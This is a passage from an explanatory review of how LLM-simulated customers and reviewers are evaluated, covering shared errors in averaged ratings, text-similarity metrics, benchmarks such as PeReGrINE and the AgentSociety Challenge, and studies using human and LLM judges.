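A similar caution applies to the earlier result that simulated and real average product ratings correlated at 0.60 on Amazon. In *What Makes a Sale?*, the simulated buyers could read real reviews with only the stars removed. They were partly translating other customers' opinions into stars, which is much easier than predicting how customers will receive a new product.

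### When averaging helps

Averaging can turn poor individual predictions into a good group estimate, but only if their errors are independent. Suppose that each simulated person's rating of a product misses the real average by a shared error $b$ plus an independent error with standard deviation $s$. The expected squared error of the average of $n$ simulated people is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

Averaging over 400 simulated people shrinks independent errors of one star to $1/\sqrt{400}$, or 0.05 stars. But if the model overrates the product by 0.3 stars every time it simulates a customer, the average will still be 0.3 stars too high, even with 40,000 simulated people.

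A shared error doesn't always change a ranking. If two products have real averages of 4.2 and 4.0, adding 0.3 to both leaves them in the right order, but adding it only to the second puts that product ahead of the first. Errors of that size would be serious in the Colgate study, where the real product averages had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

GPT-4o tended to prefer the first assistant in its prompt. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the assistants each time, so the resulting errors were independent and mostly canceled out in the group ranking, though they damaged individual rankings. If the same assistant had always come first, the group ranking would have been badly wrong too.

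A simulated panel can also contain the wrong mix of people. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) points out that researchers can fix this by giving some simulated people more weight, but reweighting won't help if the model misjudges how those people would answer. Good overall agreement can hide these misjudgments. Tigre and Souto cite the early election study by Argyle and colleagues, where simulated and real answers correlated at 0.90 or more overall but at only about 0.02 among political independents in 2020.

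In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured how much error different models share. Six models answered 60 opinion questions as people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with real surveys. The six models shared 58% of the variation in their errors, so averaging their answers couldn't remove this shared part, and checking whether they agreed couldn't reveal it. Simulating more people wouldn't have helped much either, since in a related test on questions with ordered answers, random variation between runs accounted for at most 9% of any model's squared error.

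About two thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled when Zerhoudi compared two countries' answers to one question. But this error was specific to the question, so a similar error might not cancel in product rankings. If a model overrated one shampoo for every kind of customer, the error would disappear from a comparison of how two groups feel about that shampoo, but not from a comparison of two shampoos. This is an analogy, since the study covers opinion surveys and not product ratings.

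Real answers can correct some of the shared error. Zerhoudi used data from seven countries to estimate the error on each question, then subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. This reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. A company could apply a similar correction by asking a few customers about each product, although it could then use their ratings directly.

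The formula also gives the number of real customers whose average rating would be as accurate as a simulation's. If real customers' ratings of a product have a standard deviation of one star, the average of $m$ customers has a typical error of $1/\sqrt{m}$ stars, which is 0.3 when $m$ is about 11. So a simulation with a shared error of 0.3 stars is about as accurate as a sample of 11 real customers, however many simulated customers it includes. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) develops this idea and shows that shared errors also limit the benefit of combining several models.

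*Synthetic social data* (2025) made 90 comparisons between simulated and real answers to survey questions. One randomly chosen person came closer to the full human results than the simulation did in 47.5% of cases, two people in 60.8%, and 128 people in 97.6%. The test scored the spread of answers to each question. Simulations might compare better with human samples on rankings, because an error that affects every product equally doesn't change their order.

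## How close are simulated reviews to the reviews people wrote?

Reviews are harder to compare than ratings. A researcher can subtract a predicted rating from the real one, but two reviews can match in subject, opinion or style without matching in the other two.

Suppose the reader's real review of the detective novel contains the sentence "The detective solves the case by luck and the ending is not satisfying." One model writes, "The detective solves the case by skill and the ending is very satisfying." Another writes, "Pure coincidence cracks this mystery. What a letdown." The first model's sentence has the opposite meaning despite using almost the same words as the reader's, while the second model's output contains the same complaint but none of the same words.

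### What each measure picks up

ROUGE-L measures word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. If that sequence has $L$ words, the simulated review $n$ words and the real one $m$ words,

$$P = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The first model's sentence and the reader's each have 13 words and share 11 in the same order, so it scores 0.85 despite giving the wrong opinion, while the sentence with the right opinion scores 0. METEOR, a related measure, also counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches. It gives more weight to covering the real review's words than to avoiding extra ones, which favors long texts.

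People often express the same preference in different words. In *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) created 100 short answers based on invented personas and marked the words that reflected each persona. Only 26.5% of the marked words also appeared in the persona. For example, one persona preferred headsets to earbuds, and the answer mentioned liking "the ones that cover my ears".

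BERTScore can detect similar meanings even when two reviews use different words. A language model represents each word in context as a list of numbers, and BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar one in the other review. It can match "coincidence" with "luck", but it may also give "skill" and "luck" a fairly high score, because opposites often appear in similar contexts. Researchers can also represent each review as one list of numbers and compare the two lists by cosine similarity. This works well for comparing subject matter, but a rave and a complaint about the same plot can get a high similarity score.

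BERTScore values also need a reference point. *Few-Shot and Training-Free Review Generation via Conversational Prompting* (Kusano, 2025) provides one by comparing 1,600 customers' real Amazon reviews with other customers' reviews of the same products.

| Other customer's review | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| The least similar one | 0.036 | 0.803 |
| A random one | 0.121 | 0.845 |
| The most similar one | 0.226 | 0.873 |

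On these data, a simulated review with a BERTScore of 0.85 is about as close to the real review as a stranger's would be, so the score does not mean that the simulation is 85% right.

Sentiment and emotion classifiers would detect the first model's mistake, since they estimate how positive, angry or joyful a text is. But they would also give a good score to a review that expressed hatred of the novel because of its tiny print. Style features, such as sentence length and punctuation, don't show whether the reader liked the book.

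An LLM judge can, in principle, recognise both the contradiction and the paraphrase, but its scores depend heavily on which model is used. In *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization*, Maram, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) had three models compare the same simulated emails with the real ones. Their average scores were 0.47, 0.35 and 0.42 out of 1. The largest gap between judges was twice the largest improvement any of them found over the rival system. A judge's scores are also useful only if human readers would broadly agree with them.

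The best model can depend on the measure. When Au and Lin compared four models on beauty product reviews, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest ROUGE-L and Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest BERTScore. Llama predicted the exact star rating least often (38% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-5-nano), but its errors tended to be smaller.

### The AgentSociety Challenge

In the AgentSociety Challenge, the competition for user simulators, the organisers combined several of these measures into one review score:

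$$\text{review score} = 1 - (0.25\,E + 0.25\,S + 0.5\,T).$$

$E$ is the average difference between the two reviews' emotion scores, $S$ is the difference in their sentiment, and $T$ is a topic error based on cosine similarity. The organisers call the result an error, although higher is better. They then combined it with the accuracy of the star rating.

The formula doesn't measure whether the reasons match. Suppose a simulated review of the detective novel is as negative as the reader's, but its complaint is about the dialogue. With invented errors of 0.1 for emotion, 0.1 for sentiment and 0.15 for topic, it scores 0.875. The review about coincidence has the right complaint, but it scores only 0.80 if its unusual wording raises the topic error to 0.3 and the other errors stay the same.

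Half of the score depends on emotion and sentiment, which tend to follow from the star rating, so predicting the rating well should also help with the text. The three best entries all retrieved relevant reviews, made a plan and then wrote. ASC also adjusted the model's rating using the average and variance of the user's and the item's past ratings, much like the simple baselines in recommender research. JiuWen picked out what reviewers had said about particular aspects, such as service, and guided the model with examples. STDYW let the model choose the rating, used short instructions and cleaned up the output. Yan and colleagues describe these designs but don't test their parts separately, so the competition offers little evidence of which part made the reviews more faithful.

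Using generated answers as "ground truth" causes a bigger problem, because teams may have partly learned to imitate another model's writing. This could explain why entries improved by 21.9% in the development phase, which used only generated answers, but by only 9.1% in the final, which also used real ones. The gain could also have been smaller because the final started from a higher level.

The organisers' main defence is that scores on generated and real answers correlated at 0.97 across 179 submissions, but their second analysis makes this figure hard to interpret. Scores on one sample of real answers correlated at only 0.73 with scores on another, while scores on a mixture of generated and real answers correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.75. Under standard assumptions, if two equally noisy tests correlate at 0.73, no other test can correlate with either of them at more than about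 $\sqrt{0.73}$, or 0.86. The 0.97 must therefore come from larger samples or a more varied set of submissions. A few broken submissions that failed on both kinds of answer could have raised it considerably.

### From LaMP to PeReGrINE

Much of this work builds on LaMP, a benchmark that Salemi and colleagues introduced in 2024. In LaMP, a model receives a user's past texts and has to produce a new one, but the writing tasks are short, such as headlines and tweets. A successor, LongLaMP, added full product reviews. Another, PGraphRAG, also includes other customers' reviews of the product in the prompt.

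On LongLaMP's review task, Zhang and colleagues' best trained model had a ROUGE-L of 0.278, higher than the score for even the most similar customer's review in Kusano's data. The datasets differ, so this comparison is rough. But an LLM judge gave the same model just 24.75, apparently out of 100, for agreement with the real reviews, and 65.75 for the quality of its language.

These systems search for the most relevant old reviews to put in the prompt. PGraphRAG searched with text derived from the hidden review, the kind of leak that Au and Lin tried to avoid. If the reader had titled that review "Solved by luck", such a search would tend to find other customers who complained about luck. The model could then repeat their complaint without learning anything about this reader.

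PeReGrINE, Au and Lin's benchmark, uses the product description as the search query instead and excludes all evidence dated after the hidden review. It also tests each kind of evidence separately. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B on beauty products, and lower is better in the last three columns.

| Evidence in the prompt | ROUGE-L | Departure from the user's habits | Departure from the product's other reviews | Rating MAE |
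|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product description | 0.110 | 0.274 | 0.358 | 0.90 |
| The user's past reviews | 0.114 | 0.199 | 0.503 | 0.82 |
| Other customers' reviews | 0.115 | 0.257 | 0.400 | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.123 | 0.251 | 0.399 | 0.71 |

The user's own reviews helped the model write like that user, but they made its output less similar to what people usually said about the product. Other customers' reviews were more useful for predicting the rating. Combining all the information gave the smallest rating error and the most text overlap with the real reviews, though the gains in overlap were small.

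Au and Lin call the two departure measures user dissonance and product dissonance. User dissonance is a weighted sum of the differences between the simulated review and the person's past reviews in style, sentiment, rating and length.

Product dissonance combines a review's distance from the centre of the product's other reviews with the difference in the aspects discussed. A third measure, sentiment dissonance, checks whether the generated text matches its own rating and whether both match the real review.

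User dissonance measures consistency with past habits, not accuracy. If our reader usually gives five stars and writes warmly, a warm five-star review of the detective novel would score better than the two-star complaint they actually wrote. Product dissonance has a similar weakness. Au and Lin acknowledge that it may penalise an unusual but valid observation, which is often the most personal part of a review.

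Relying on a customer's past reviews can also lead a model to invent facts. In one of Au and Lin's examples, a customer gave a product four stars with mild complaints about wear and dryness. The model predicted two stars and described a packaging or shipping failure that the customer never mentioned. Au and Lin suspect that the model relied too heavily on complaints in the customer's earlier reviews.

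Au and Lin also reran the earlier methods on 100 beauty products, with the same time cutoffs and output format for each.

| Method | Text ROUGE-L | Text METEOR | Rating MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP-style prompt | 0.145 | 0.118 | 0.30 |
| PGraphRAG | 0.148 | 0.126 | 0.29 |
| PeReGrINE, separate prompts | 0.160 | 0.144 | 0.33 |
| PeReGrINE, one review for everything | 0.128 | 0.167 | 0.94 |

PeReGrINE's separate prompts produced text slightly closer to the customers' reviews than the older methods did, but slightly less accurate ratings. The last row, where the model generated the rating, title and text together in one review, matters more for simulation. The model gave five stars in 85 of 100 cases, while only 54 of the customers did, and the rating error almost tripled. METEOR still rose to its highest value, apparently because the reviews were longer.

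Au and Lin attribute the drop mainly to the change in format, since separate prompts let the model handle each task on its own. But the parts of a customer's review belong together, and a simulator that needs a separate prompt for each part may produce a two-star rating and a glowing text for the same book.

### Telling the model the real rating

PeReGrINE at least asks the model to work out whether the person liked the product. Some studies give that away in the prompt.

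*NextQuill* (Zhao, You and colleagues, 2025) gives the model the item's description, the person's real star rating and the title of the hidden review, so the model only has to write the body. Maram and colleagues also include the real rating in their prompt, although their data comes from the AgentSociety Challenge, where entrants had to predict it.

| Study | Model receives the real rating | Model receives the real title |
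|---|---|---|
| AgentSociety Challenge | No | No |
| PeReGrINE | No | No |
| Kusano | No | No |
| Maram and colleagues | Yes | No |
| NextQuill | Yes | Yes |

This set-up is reasonable for a writing assistant, because a customer who wants help with a review already knows how many stars they are giving. But it doesn't test whether a model can simulate a customer's opinion. Given the reader's two-star rating of the detective novel, a model can write a plausible complaint without any information about their taste. The title "Solved by luck" also reveals what the complaint is about.

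One of NextQuill's own examples shows how much such information can raise the score. A customer reviewed a novel called *The Sound of Light* under the title "WWII historical romance". Of the 39 words in the real review, 28 also appear in the generated review in the same order, which gives a ROUGE-L of about 0.67. But four of those words are the novel's title and three are the review title from the prompt. Another 14 come from a statement that the review is unbiased and a thank-you to the publisher and NetGalley, which provides advance copies. The customer probably uses similar wording in other reviews. The remaining seven words include only one opinion, that the book is "well written".

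In another example, the title of the customer's real review called a Barenaked Ladies album easily the best they owned. A rival system given that title wrote that the album was "easily the best album I own". NextQuill's review didn't copy the phrase, but it listed "The Boys Are Back In Town", a Thin Lizzy song, among the album's songs. None of the overlap measures checks such facts.

These are individual examples, and the average scores were much lower. With a 3-billion-parameter model, NextQuill's ROUGE-L on books was 0.127, compared with 0.084 for the strongest competing method trained the same way for all users. An LLM judge gave NextQuill 2.15 out of 4, the highest score of any method, on a scale where 2 means moderately relevant with inaccuracies. Zhao and colleagues show that their training method makes better use of the information it receives, but these gains can't establish that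 it predicts opinions.

Maram and colleagues have a second model compare each draft with the person's past reviews and comment on its tone, vocabulary, sentence structure and relevance. The first model then revises the draft. After five rounds, the judge's average score on Yelp rose from 0.496 to 0.543. With GPT-5 mini as the critic, separate scores for style and content both improved, with content rising from 0.427 to 0.502. The prompt already included the rating, so the content score doesn't measure whether the model could predict if the customer was satisfied.

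In another test, the judge compared the generated reviews with the person's past reviews instead of the hidden one. Maram and colleagues argue that this is a better test of personalisation, since the hidden review is only one of many the person might have written. That's a fair argument for style, but the most important evidence about opinions is what the person said about this item, which the judge no longer sees. The test also favours their method, which chooses between drafts by estimating which one the person is more likely to have written, using nearly the same criteria as the judge.

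### Closer to this person than to a stranger?

To show that a simulation captures an individual, researchers could compare the simulated review with the person's real review and with another customer's review of the same item. Let $\hat{r}_{ui}$ be the simulated review by user $u$ of item $i$, $r_{ui}$ the real one, $r_{vi}$ a review of that item by another customer $v$, and $s$ a measure of similarity. Over $n$ cases, the simulation's win rate is

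$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(u,i)} \mathbb{1}\big[s(\hat{r}_{ui}, r_{ui}) > s(\hat{r}_{ui}, r_{vi})\big].$$

If $v$ is a random customer and there are no ties, a simulator that knows only the item should score about 50%. $v$ should be someone who gave the item the same star rating as the customer being simulated. Otherwise, a model could score above 50% by predicting the rating correctly and writing a generic review to match.

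In a close variant, Kusano used two prompts. The ordinary prompt listed a customer's five most recent earlier reviews and asked for the next one. The second presented nearly the same material as a conversation in which the model had already written most of those reviews and the customer had approved them. For each of 400 customers, Kusano then ranked the generated review among other customers' reviews of the same product by similarity to the customer's real review. Half the products in the full dataset had at least 60 other reviewers.

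The table shows how often the generated review ranked in the top five and how well the generated reviews matched the real ones in sentiment (positive, neutral or negative). Macro-F1 measures the sentiment match with a score out of 100 that counts the three categories equally.

| Model | Top five, ordinary prompt | Top five, conversation | Sentiment match, ordinary prompt | Sentiment match, conversation |
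|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 17.2% | 35.0% | 33.3 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.2% | 46.8% | 37.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.0% | 42.5% | 33.4 | 40.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.8% | 41.5% | 40.3 | 37.4 |

A random customer's review reached the top five 16.7% of the time and scored 34.7 for sentiment, so with the ordinary prompt, the models' reviews were hardly closer to the real ones than a stranger's. The conversation format at least doubled the top-five rate for every model, so results from ordinary prompting may understate what models can learn from a few reviews.

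The sentiment scores suggest that much of the improvement was in style. GPT-4.1 mini reached the top five twice as often with the conversation, but its sentiment match was about the same as a random customer's. Claude Sonnet 4's sentiment match fell. Llama and GPT-4.1 improved on both measures, so the conversation may have helped them with opinions too.

Kusano's example of a music review fits this explanation. The customer wrote two short sentences praising the Moody Blues' unique sound. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a long review full of song titles and product details. With the conversation, it wrote a few plain sentences that also praised the band's unique sound, much as the customer had praised singers' voices in earlier reviews. In the larger test of 1,600 customers, the basic conversation format reproduced 13 real reviews exactly, compared with one for the ordinary prompt.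 This is most likely because those customers post the same text for several products.

Kusano's ranking also differs from the win rate in what it compares. It asks whether the generated review is closer to the real one than other customers' reviews are, and a sufficiently bland review could pass. Suppose every review of a product is a point scattered around a common centre $c$, with $r_{ui} = c + e_u$ and independent deviations that average zero and have an expected squared length of $\sigma^2$. Then

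$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r_{ui} - r_{vi}\rVert^2 = 2\sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r_{ui} - c\rVert^2 = \sigma^2.$$

A review at the centre contains nothing personal, but it is typically closer to any one customer's review than another customer's review is. The win rate avoids this problem because such a review is equally close to everyone's on average, so it scores only about 50%.

Researchers could strengthen the test by generating a second review from a stranger's profile, as Ryu and Yanaka did for ratings when they swapped in other people's reviews. If the second review is just as close to the real one, the model has not used anything specific to this person. They would also need to remove stock phrases, such as thanks to a publisher, or compare only the opinions. For the detective novel, a good comparison would be another two-star review that complains about the dialogue. A faithful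 simulation of our reader should be closer to our reader's complaint about luck than to that review.

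## What do human judges find when they read simulated reviews?

Text measures can give a high score to a contradiction or a low score to a good paraphrase, so researchers also ask people to read simulated reviews. These readers can judge different things depending on what they know. A stranger sees only the review and perhaps a product description, and can say whether the review sounds like a real customer. An annotator also sees the customer's real review or earlier reviews, and can compare the simulation with them. The customer being simulated knows what they thought of the product, including things they never wrote down.

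A simulated review is plausible if a real person could have written it, and accurate if it says what the person being simulated said about the same item. Suppose again that our reader gave the detective novel two stars because the detective solves the case by luck.

| Simulated review | Plausible | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| "Two stars. Was really enjoying it until he just stumbles on the answer. Pure luck." | Yes | Yes |
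| "Couldn't put it down!! Stayed up till 2 to finish it. Five stars." | Yes | No |
| "Two stars. Whilst the narrative is a rich tapestry of suspense, its resolution is contingent upon luck." | No | Yes |
| "Five stars. This detective novel is durable, easy to clean and ideal for all occasions." | No | No |

A stranger would probably notice something wrong with the tapestry and the easy-to-clean novel. But the complaint about luck and the rave about staying up late both sound like real customers wrote them, and a stranger can't tell which one matches our reader.

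A high plausibility score therefore doesn't show that a simulated review is accurate. If researchers shuffled the simulated reviews among customers, strangers would give them the same plausibility scores, because the texts wouldn't have changed. Even a real review by another customer, though plausible, may say the opposite of what the customer being simulated thinks.

### Strangers

Readers who don't know the reviewer can no longer reliably tell well-made generated reviews from real ones. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 adults in the UK 50 reviews of home and kitchen products, 25 written by Amazon customers and 25 generated by OpenAI's o1. Participants marked each review as real or fake and rated their confidence. They were right 50.8% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Their average confidence was 67, apparently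 out of 100, and more confident people weren't more accurate.

The participants judged 65.8% of the real reviews and 64.2% of the generated ones to be real. There was little sign that even a minority could tell the two apart. Tossing a coin for all 50 reviews would have produced scores with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the actual figure was 8. Younger people did slightly better, but familiarity with language models made no difference.

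The researchers measured the length, tone and errors of thousands of real reviews, then prompted o1 to write casually, vary the length and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. A simpler prompt might have produced reviews that were easier to spot.

Meng and colleagues inferred which cues people used from the reviews those people misjudged. The star rating had the strongest association with these misjudgements. The higher a real review's rating, the less often people recognised it as real (a correlation of -0.72). The higher a generated review's rating, the more often they recognised it as fake (0.75). People seem to distrust glowing reviews, real or generated, a tendency Meng and colleagues call a scepticism bias. Writing mistakes may have made real reviews more convincing, but that correlation (0.35) wasn't statistically significant with only 25 real reviews.

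This scepticism could mislead someone developing a simulator. Many real customers give five stars and write enthusiastically. A faithful simulation would do the same, and strangers would more often call it fake. The developer could make the review seem more plausible by adding a small complaint, even if the customer had none.

The study tests only whether the generated reviews are plausible. It doesn't test whether they resemble a particular customer's reviews, because the researchers gave o1 product information but no customer's past reviews.

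### Annotators who know the person's writing

Annotators can judge whether a text resembles a particular person's writing if they see earlier samples of it. In *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested trained raters, mostly on Amazon reviews. Raters read examples of a person's past writing, then chose which of two new texts was more likely to be by the same author. In some pairs, one text was real and the other came from T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task. The raters picked the real text in about 70% of these pairs, while PaLM 2, a larger Google model used as a judge, picked it in about 90%.

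The raters often disagreed. Two raters judged each case, and their agreement was 0.63 on authorship, 0.65 on the quality of the text and 0.61 on its relevance. The study doesn't name the statistic, but if these are the shares of cases on which the two raters agreed, tossing coins would have produced about 0.5. The raters spent an average of six minutes on each case, so they probably didn't disagree mainly because they rushed.

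PaLM 2 may have scored 90% without recognising each author. One of the two texts always came from a fairly weak model, so a judge could find the real one by rejecting the text that sounded more artificial. LLM judges did much worse on the more convincing reviews in Meng and colleagues' study. Seven models judged the same 50 reviews as the human participants and were right between 36% and 50% of the time. Together they recognised only 9% of the generated reviews as fake, and o1 labelled almost all of its own reviews as real.

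Wang, Jiang and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem. T5-XXL wrote each text twice, once with the right person's past writing in the prompt and once with a stranger's. Both versions were machine-written, so the judge, PaLM 2, couldn't choose between them by spotting the artificial one. It rated the version based on the right person's writing as closer to that person in 68.3% of cases and the other version as closer in 26.8%, with ties in the rest.

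The right history therefore made a recognisable difference. But the prompt also contained the real review's title, and replacing it with someone else's had almost exactly the same effect (68.2%). PaLM 2's judgments of likeness depended partly on a title that a simulator wouldn't have when predicting a new review. The researchers didn't repeat the swapped-history test with human raters.

An annotator can learn from past writing how a person usually writes and what they tend to like, but not what they thought of this item. The same limit applies to the chat messages in the 2026 study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, where people who saw a user's history often mistook the generated message for the real one. To check the opinion, an annotator needs the real review. Our reader would know whether "the ending came out of nowhere" is the same complaint as "the detective got lucky", but annotators may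 disagree about that even with the real review in front of them.

### The person being simulated

Wu and colleagues asked the people being simulated to judge the results. They recruited 111 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and built the simulation profiles from their answers to questions about their background, values and way of communicating. Each participant then read a post from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and wrote a reply of at least 40 words. In one post, a father had cancelled a family holiday because his stepdaughters hid his daughter's passport to make her stay home and babysit.

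Participants then saw three simulated replies in random order. One came from HumanLM, which the researchers had trained to match users' underlying views and emotions. The others came from Qwen3-8B, HumanLM's base model, and from a version of Qwen3-8B trained with more standard reinforcement learning. Participants described how each reply was similar to and different from their own, then rated its similarity and human-likeness from 1 to 10.

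HumanLM's replies averaged 6.5 for similarity. 55.9% of participants found them "mostly similar" or "nearly identical" to their own, compared with 45.0% for the better of the two alternatives. Elsewhere the paper gives 68.6% for HumanLM without explaining the difference. The lower figure looks more reliable because it equals 62 of the 111 participants, while no whole number of participants gives 68.6%.

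HumanLM's reply was the most similar of the three for 41.4% of participants, compared with 30.6% for the original Qwen3-8B and 27.9% for the version with standard training. This lead is modest, since three equally good models would each win about a third of the time, but HumanLM's advantage in similarity scores over each of the other two was statistically significant.

Because participants rated the same replies for both plausibility and accuracy, the results also show how often replies were plausible but inaccurate. HumanLM's reply seemed at least "quite natural" to 85 participants (76.6%), but only 62 found it mostly similar to their own. So at least 23 people, about a fifth of the total, read a reply that sounded human but didn't closely match what they had written. For the original Qwen3-8B, the same calculation gives at least 27%.

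The study doesn't show how much of the similarity was specific to each participant. Most people would probably side with the father whose stepdaughters hid the passport, so another participant's reply might also have seemed "mostly similar". For some participants, the researchers could have used other people's replies to the same post as a baseline for the 55.9%, since the 111 people answered posts drawn from a set of only 79.

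The participants also knew that all three replies were AI-generated, which may have made them more critical or more easily impressed. Fluent text may sway people too. Someone who wrote a hurried 40 words might feel that a well-organised reply says what they meant, even if it makes points they hadn't considered.

It's also unclear whether the result would hold for products. The profile questions covered values, forgiveness and handling conflict, which are relevant to a family dispute but have little to do with taste in detective novels. On the researchers' own benchmark, an LLM judge scored HumanLM's agreement with real users at 25.6 out of 100 for posts from the same Reddit forum and 18.5 for Amazon book reviews. The book profiles came from people's past reviews, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to expect a better result for books.

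### When a language model does the judging

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many researchers use an LLM judge instead. *SimUSER* and *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) both report "human-likeness" scores given by GPT-4o, with no human raters. GPT-4o read records of simulated users browsing and rating recommended items, and scored them from 1 (most like an AI) to 5 (most like a human). Both papers justify this by citing 2023 research in which LLM evaluators performed about as well as human ones.

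The studies measured the accuracy of the predicted ratings separately. The table gives the results for films from MovieLens, including those of two earlier simulators, RecAgent and Agent4Rec. AlignUSER+ is AlignUSER with extra memory and reasoning steps.

| Simulator | Human-likeness, scored by GPT-4o | Rating RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| RecAgent | 3.01 | 1.10 |
| Agent4Rec | 3.04 | 0.76 |
| SimUSER | 4.41 | 0.50 |
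| AlignUSER | 4.53 | 0.47 |
| AlignUSER+ | 4.58 | 0.43 |

The simulators with higher human-likeness scores also had lower rating errors, but neither measure can replace the other. GPT-4o gave RecAgent and Agent4Rec almost the same human-likeness score, although RecAgent's RMSE was 0.34 stars higher.

The lowest rating errors also need an independent check. AlignUSER+ had an RMSE of 0.43 stars on MovieLens-1M, less than half that of the best system in Kang and colleagues' comparison, which used the same dataset. The 2009 study found an RMSE of 0.56 to 0.82 stars between people's repeated ratings of the same films, which implies that the lowest achievable RMSE is about 0.39 to 0.58 stars. AlignUSER+ would therefore have little or no room left to improve.

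There are several reasons to be careful with the human-likeness scores. Neither study had GPT-4o score the records of real users, so it's unclear whether a real person would get a 5 or a 3.5. Meng and colleagues tested GPT-4o as one of seven judges, and it identified only 9% of the generated reviews as generated. According to *SimUSER*, Agent4Rec seemed artificial partly because it gave similar items very different ratings, but real people do that too. Our reader may love one detective novel and hate the next, and a simulation that captured this might score lower for it.

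Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, compared LLM judges with people directly. They had 216 people and 14 models rate short explanations of film recommendations from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including how satisfying and how persuasive they were. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

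where $D_o$ is the disagreement between raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

| Raters compared | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| People with each other | 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the type of explanation |
| Small models with each other | 0.03 |
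| Large open models with each other | 0.21 |
| People with Grok 4.1 Fast, the closest model | 0.45 |

The people hardly agreed with each other. Their average ratings agreed more with Grok's, probably because averaging the ratings of about 17 people per explanation cancelled out many of their personal differences. Grok's ranking of the explanations was also moderately similar to people's, with a Kendall's tau of 0.41.

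An LLM judge may therefore be a reasonable substitute for the average reader when a company is choosing between explanations. It's less useful for deciding whether a simulated review captures one customer, because the simulation should reproduce how that customer differs from the average reader.

People and LLM judges also shared some questionable preferences. Both gave higher ratings to longer explanations (correlations of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for LLMs) and to explanations that were harder to read. People most liked the explanations generated from a prompt that left out the user's viewing history and how the recommender had chosen the film. Without this information, the model writing the explanations tended to invent the user's preferences. The LLM judges slightly preferred explanations based on the real history, but Wardatzky and colleagues conclude that neither people nor LLMs reliably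 detect false content.

These were explanations rather than reviews, and the raters weren't the users whose histories the researchers had used. But annotators who read simulated reviews face a similar problem. If a simulated review mentions a torn cover that the customer never complained about, the detail may make the review more convincing to anyone who can't check it.

Wu and colleagues' results hint that an LLM judge can also disagree with the people being simulated. On their Reddit benchmark, the LLM judge scored Qwen3-8B higher after standard training (23.8) than before it (20.4). But among the 111 participants, three more people chose the original model's reply as the most similar than chose the trained version's. This is weak evidence because the difference is small and the benchmark used other users with different profiles. A stronger test would have the LLM judge score the same replies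 that the participants rated.

### How to run a better rater study

A sound study would start with customers who have just reviewed a product, so that the model can't have seen their reviews in training. For each customer, the researchers would prepare two simulated reviews, one based on the customer's own profile and one on a stranger's. As a decoy, they would add a real review of the same product by someone else who gave it the same number of stars.

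The customer would read these texts without knowing where they came from, choose the one closest to their own opinion, and mark any statement they disagree with. The researchers could first have an editor rewrite all the texts in the same plain style to reduce the influence of fluent writing. They would need the original versions for a separate question about style.

Annotators who have read the customer's real review would choose between the same options as the customer. At least two annotators would judge each case so that the researchers can measure their agreement. Strangers would rate only plausibility. If the annotators' choices usually match the customers', future studies could use annotators alone. The researchers should also test an LLM judge against the customers' choices rather than the average opinion of strangers.

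The most informative result would be how often customers prefer the simulation based on their own profile to the one based on a stranger's. If the profile adds nothing, they should prefer it about half the time. With 111 customers making one choice each, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so a result of 55% would be inconclusive. With 400 customers, the margin falls to about five points.

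The decoy shows whether the simulation is closer to the customer's opinion than a real review by someone with the same overall verdict. The researchers could also include each customer's own review, rewritten in the same plain style as the others, to see how well customers recognise their own opinions. If customers choose their own review only 80% of the time, even a good simulation is unlikely to be chosen more often.

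## Why do simulated reviewers come out too favourable and too alike?

Simulated review text tends to be too positive, though simulated star ratings are sometimes too low. When a model in Au and Lin's study wrote whole reviews, it gave five stars to 85 of 100 beauty products, while real customers gave five stars to 54. The digital twins in the Columbia mega-study stayed too close to the model's default answers, which suggests that models make different people too alike. Some similarity is expected, however, because even ideal predictions would vary less than real ratings do.

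### Too active, too alike and too polite

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniBehavior, a benchmark built from the records of 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app that also sells products. The records cover three months of 2025 and contain 2.12 million interactions, including views, likes, purchases and messages to customer service. A model receives a user's profile, past behaviour and current situation, such as a video or a product, and predicts what the user will do.

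The best of the 11 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 overall. Three people who attempted a sample of the tasks with the same information averaged 56.11. The models did learn something from each user's history. In a separate test, Qwen3-235B had an AUC of 0.67 when given the user's own history. When given another user's history, its AUC was 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

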